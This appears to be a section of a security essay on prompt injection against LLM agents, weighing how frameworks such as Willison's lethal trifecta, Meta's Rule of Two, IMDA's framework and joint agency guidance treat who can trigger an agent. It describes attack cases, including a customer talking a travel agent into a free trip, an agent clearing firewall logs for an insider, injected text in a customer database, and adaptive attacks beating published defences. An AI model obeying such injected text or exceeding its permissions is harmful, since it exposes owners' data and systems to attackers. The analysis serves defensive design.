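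The list of trusted senders comes closest to controlling the trigger. If every accepted email starts the assistant, the list also determines who can start it. But Meta includes the list to keep hostile text away from the model, and the rule has no separate property for who starts the assistant.

### Comparing an open agent with a private one

Suppose two agents use the same model, can read the same private files and can post messages outside the organisation. One is a triage agent that starts whenever anyone opens an issue on a public repository. The other is a research assistant that starts only when its owner asks, but it reads public web pages.

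| | Triage agent | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' text | Yes | Yes |
| Can read private files | Yes | Yes |
| Can send data out | Yes | Yes |
| Result under the lethal trifecta | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Result under the Rule of Two | Needs supervision | Needs supervision |
| Strangers can start it | Yes | No |

Both frameworks give the two agents the same result, although an attacker can try far more often against the triage agent. Those extra attempts can make the triage agent more likely to be hijacked, even if each one is less likely to work. Suppose each injection has a 0.1% chance of working on the triage agent and a 2% chance on the assistant, and that attempts are independent. A stranger who opens 500 issues has a 39% chance of hijacking the triage agent at least once. If the owner's research leads the assistant to a hostile page five times, the assistant has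 about a 10% chance of being hijacked.

Willison would probably say that both designs need changing, so the difference hardly matters. He calls blocking 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security, because an attacker will look for the other 5%. A yes-or-no rule fits that view and is easy for a developer to apply, but it is less helpful to a company that already runs 50 agents with all three properties and has to decide which to fix first.

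The frameworks do distinguish between the two agents if their tools differ. If the triage agent can only read public data and choose labels, it has only properties A and C, so it satisfies the Rule of Two. The assistant still has all three properties, so it does not satisfy the rule. This makes sense because the assistant could do far more harm.

In a November 2025 entry in his series *Prompt injection*, Willison praised the Rule of Two but objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also relabelled the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

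On Ayzenberg's reading, whether the labeller has all three properties depends on what its labels trigger. If a label causes the project to publish a release, the labeller can affect a sensitive system and so has all three. An owner who looked only at the agent's own tools could easily miss this.

An agent that strangers can start but can't send text to would also pass the Rule of Two. If it runs on every new issue but reads only a file the maintainers wrote, it lacks property A, so the rule allows it to have both B and C. A stranger could still run up the owner's bill by opening issues. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against other threats to agents.

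Fendley and colleagues call a workflow hijackable if an outsider's text enters the prompt, credentials are available during the run, and the agent can find and disclose them. These conditions are close to Willison's three. The researchers separately list what an attacker has to do to exploit such a workflow, beginning with triggering the agent. That extra condition lets them distinguish the triage agent from the assistant.

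### When the stranger is the user

Another of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that can make bookings. Meta says it has property A because it searches the web, and property B because it holds the user's private information. To satisfy the rule, the assistant asks a person to confirm each action, such as paying a deposit, and opens only web addresses from trusted sources.

Requiring the customer's confirmation protects the customer from a hostile web page, but it doesn't protect the travel company when the customer is the attacker. A customer who had talked the agent into a free trip, as in Tenable's test, would confirm the booking. Meta describes prompt injection mainly as a threat to the agent's user. That works well for a personal assistant, but when anyone can start the agent, the user may be the attacker.

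Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. Many agents that start on an event run in the background so that their owners don't have to handle each item themselves. Meta hopes that other agents could eventually do some of this supervision.

### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations that want to deploy agents. It treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood and lists factors for each. The impact factors are how much error the task tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data, its access to outside systems, the range of actions it can take, and whether those actions are reversible.

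The January version of IMDA's framework had three factors for likelihood, and version 1.5, from May, added two more. The last column of the table shows whether an assessor's answer would change if the owner of a private agent let strangers start it.

| Likelihood factor | What the assessor considers | Effect of letting strangers start the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the agent plans its own work or follows a set procedure | None |
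| Task complexity | How many steps and how much analysis the task needs | None |
| External systems | Whether the agent is exposed to outside systems, and who maintains them | Possibly, if the event comes from an outside system |
| Outside provider (added in May) | Whether another organisation provides or operates the agent | None |
| System complexity (added in May) | Whether there are several agents, feedback loops and so on | None |

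The factor for external systems is the closest to trigger exposure. IMDA contrasts an agent that reads only an internal knowledge base, maintained by a trusted team, with one that reads the web. But outsiders can sometimes write to a system that a trusted team maintains. In the ForcedLeak attack, the hostile text entered the company's own customer database through a public web form. An assessor who asked only who maintained that database could have rated the agent's exposure as low.

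IMDA says the list isn't exhaustive. It also recommends threat modelling (working out how an attacker might compromise the system) and a form of taint analysis it calls "taint tracing". Someone who did both for the triage agent would find the path from a stranger's issue to the model, and would probably notice that the issue also starts the run. But noticing this depends on the assessor's care, since neither version's table would prompt them to write it down.

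A small change in wording also moved IMDA's framework slightly further from the subject of outside triggers. In January, IMDA's definition of autonomy included an agent's freedom to choose when and how it acts, but the May definition covers only how it acts.

Some of the case studies in version 1.5 do mention triggers. The bank OCBC built agents that draft reports on where a private client's wealth came from. OCBC lists "no self-initiation" as a limit on their autonomy, because they run only when a predefined workflow triggers them. But an outsider's action can still start a predefined workflow. The agents also read documents that clients supply. If one contains an injection, OCBC has other protection because people review the results before the bank relies on them.

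Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to handle every internal IT request. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier, in which the agent proposes an action and the person who made the request confirms it, as with Meta's travel assistant. None of these criteria covers who made the request. An internal system presumably requires a login, but the same scores would be much less reassuring for a help desk that anyone could email.

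IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is the most direct about who can trigger an agent. It describes the agent's default settings as permissive and tells organisations to restrict access to its messaging channels. It also recommends giving the agent its own identity and credentials, and testing the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

The framework also includes a general rule that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If owners applied this rule to everyone who can start an agent, an agent that strangers could start would have almost no permissions. But IMDA's wording refers to the person who authorises the agent. For an event-triggered agent, that is normally the owner who set it up, and the owner may have a lot of authority.

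### Joint guidance from six security agencies

CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents on 1 May, written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes triggers in an agent's design and defines them as the conditions on which the agent acts. One of its first examples is an agent that monitors email and downloads malware by following instructions in a phishing message.

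The agencies also discuss callers under the heading of privilege, warning that people with few permissions could use an agent as a confused deputy. In one scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even when the request comes from outside the privileged IT group.

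Unlike the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two, that scenario separates the agent's authority from the caller's. The caller is an employee, though, and the agencies use the example to show how agents behave unexpectedly. In another scenario, an agent sorts customers' support tickets and can look up their accounts. Customers can presumably trigger it by writing a ticket, but the attacker gets in through a compromised scheduling component instead.

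The agencies warn against checking permissions only when a system starts up, because an attacker can exploit a permission granted earlier. They want developers to validate all input and have agents consider how trustworthy each source is. Their advice on identity is mostly about the agents. Each should have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and the system should refuse any agent that isn't listed. This would stop an unknown agent from starting a listed one, but the registry doesn't cover people who trigger an agent by opening an issue or sending an email.

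The guidance also covers attacks that waste an agent's resources, including "sponge" attacks that make it use too much computing power or too many paid requests. Unlike the Rule of Two, this part of the guidance would lead an owner to consider a stranger who only wants to run up the bill.

For threat modelling, the agencies refer readers to OWASP's work on AI security and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Their overall advice, which is stricter than any of these checks, is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An agent within these limits could do little damage no matter who triggered it, but many of the agents in the GitHub studies would not meet them.

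### On whose behalf an agent acts

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. It explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do.

This question suits an agent that an employee starts, but it is harder to answer for the issue labeller. The labeller works for the maintainers and uses their repository's credentials, but a stranger started it and supplied its input. Answering "the maintainers" would be correct but would leave out the stranger.

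*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by which of seven layers of an agent they concern, such as memory or tools, and by how quickly an attack takes effect, but not by who can trigger the agent.

On the timing dimension, Chu counts an attack as lasting across sessions only if something enters the agent's memory. This apparently excludes some indirect triggering, where planted text waits for an insider, such as an email that sits in an inbox for a month before an employee's question leads Copilot to it. Chu categorized the papers without a second person to check them, so the counts are approximate.

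### What injection test results are tied to

Model developers publish injection test results in system cards. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures discussed earlier vary by type of attack, number of attempts, and setting, such as a browser or a coding task. None of them is tied to who can start the agent. Developers test a model before most owners have chosen a trigger for it, and the same model may later run in both a private assistant and a public labeller.

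Owners can best relate these results to their own agents by comparing the number of attempts an attacker would get. Anthropic's Gray Swan figures are based on 15 attempts, which may be more than an attacker would get through a page that the research assistant visits once, but is too few to represent an agent that strangers can start all day.

A single success rate also doesn't show why attacks failed. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) proposes recording four outcomes instead. The model may refuse, it may begin the attack and then stop, it may carry out the attack but the software around it blocks the result, or the attack may succeed. Han built a collection of 1,000 cases from 15 combinations of agents and models to try out the method.

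With these categories, a developer can see whether to improve the model or the software around it, but they only describe what happens after the hostile text reaches the model. If a caller check stops the run before then, the result fits none of the four. A test organised this way would therefore give an owner no credit for a check that blocked every stranger.

### Restricting who can start the agent

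The first of two aims behind Wiz's advice for GitHub workflows is to let only trusted people control an agent's input. In practice, Wiz mostly recommends checks on who starts the run. The Open Source Security Foundation gave similar advice after the hackerbot-claw attacks. Han reports a related recommendation to limit which credentials can trigger which actions when agents take tasks from other agents.

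The best argument for restricting who can start an agent is that it doesn't depend on the model. An attacker who can't start the agent can't keep trying new wording or run up the bill. The author filter stopped all nine attacks in the live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, and restrictions on callers helped several large projects block the prt-scan campaign.

The main objection to checking who calls an agent is that an outsider can trigger it indirectly by getting an insider to start it, and the check will let the insider through. Caller checks also do little to help owners who want strangers to start their agents, such as those that handle a customer service inbox or label public issues.

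These objections show that a caller check can't be the only protection, and Wiz combines it with limits on harm. But the objections aren't a reason to treat the check as secondary where an owner can use one.

### Assuming the injection will succeed

Wiz also aims to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. It tells owners to assume that an injection will succeed if an attacker controls the input. Meta and Willison make a similar assumption, and the six security agencies recommend isolating agents and giving them as few privileges as possible. On this view, who can start the agent matters less than what it could do once hijacked.

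In support, Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%. Participants in a 500-person contest defeated all 12 defences.

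Limiting the harm an agent can do also protects against indirect triggering, because the agent can't use a permission it lacks, no matter who started the run. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed the data thefts he lists by closing the route the data left by.

But the evidence from the adaptive attacks also supports restricting who can trigger the agent. One of the methods let an attacking model interact with the defended system over 32 sessions of five rounds each and observe its answers. A stranger who can open issues and read the agent's comments has that kind of access, unlike the author of a web page that somebody's private assistant may visit once. The difference is smaller if the attacker can practise on a copy, as Khan did with Cline's public workflow.

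The assumption is also more pessimistic than recent results. Current models refuse most attacks, and the agents that hackerbot-claw targeted refused all four attempts. The assumption is still prudent as a design rule, because removing a permission the agent doesn't need takes little effort. But it assigns the same likelihood to an agent anyone can start and one that nobody outside can, so an assessment that relied on it alone would rank agents only by the damage they could do.

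Owners can't always cut an agent's permissions far enough, because an agent that reviews code needs the kind of file-reading tool that exposed a key in Microsoft's test.

### Relying on safe defaults

Wang and colleagues argue that developers of reusable actions should build in access control, because workflow authors in their sample rarely added it. Wiz makes the same recommendation and adds that developers should document who can trigger an action and log a warning when a configuration is dangerous.

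A default protects people who have never thought about the problem, and one change by a developer can reach thousands of projects. Wiz says people without write access shouldn't be able to supply input to the model by default. This is stricter than the checks it holds up as examples, in Claude Code Action and Codex Action. Those checks test who starts the run, so a maintainer can still start either agent on a stranger's text.

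Owners can also switch a default off, as Cline's maintainers and the owners of the ambient-code reviewer did. The log of that reviewer's run contained the kind of warning Wiz recommends, but such a warning helps only if someone reads it before an attack, and the workflow still ran for hackerbot-claw.

Willison doubts that vendors can solve the problem once people combine tools from different sources. No single developer sees the whole combination, so each tool may have reasonable defaults while the agent can read private data, take in strangers' text and send messages out. This objection is strongest for personal assistants with many connected tools and weaker for a GitHub action, where one developer controls the step that calls the model and can check who started the run.
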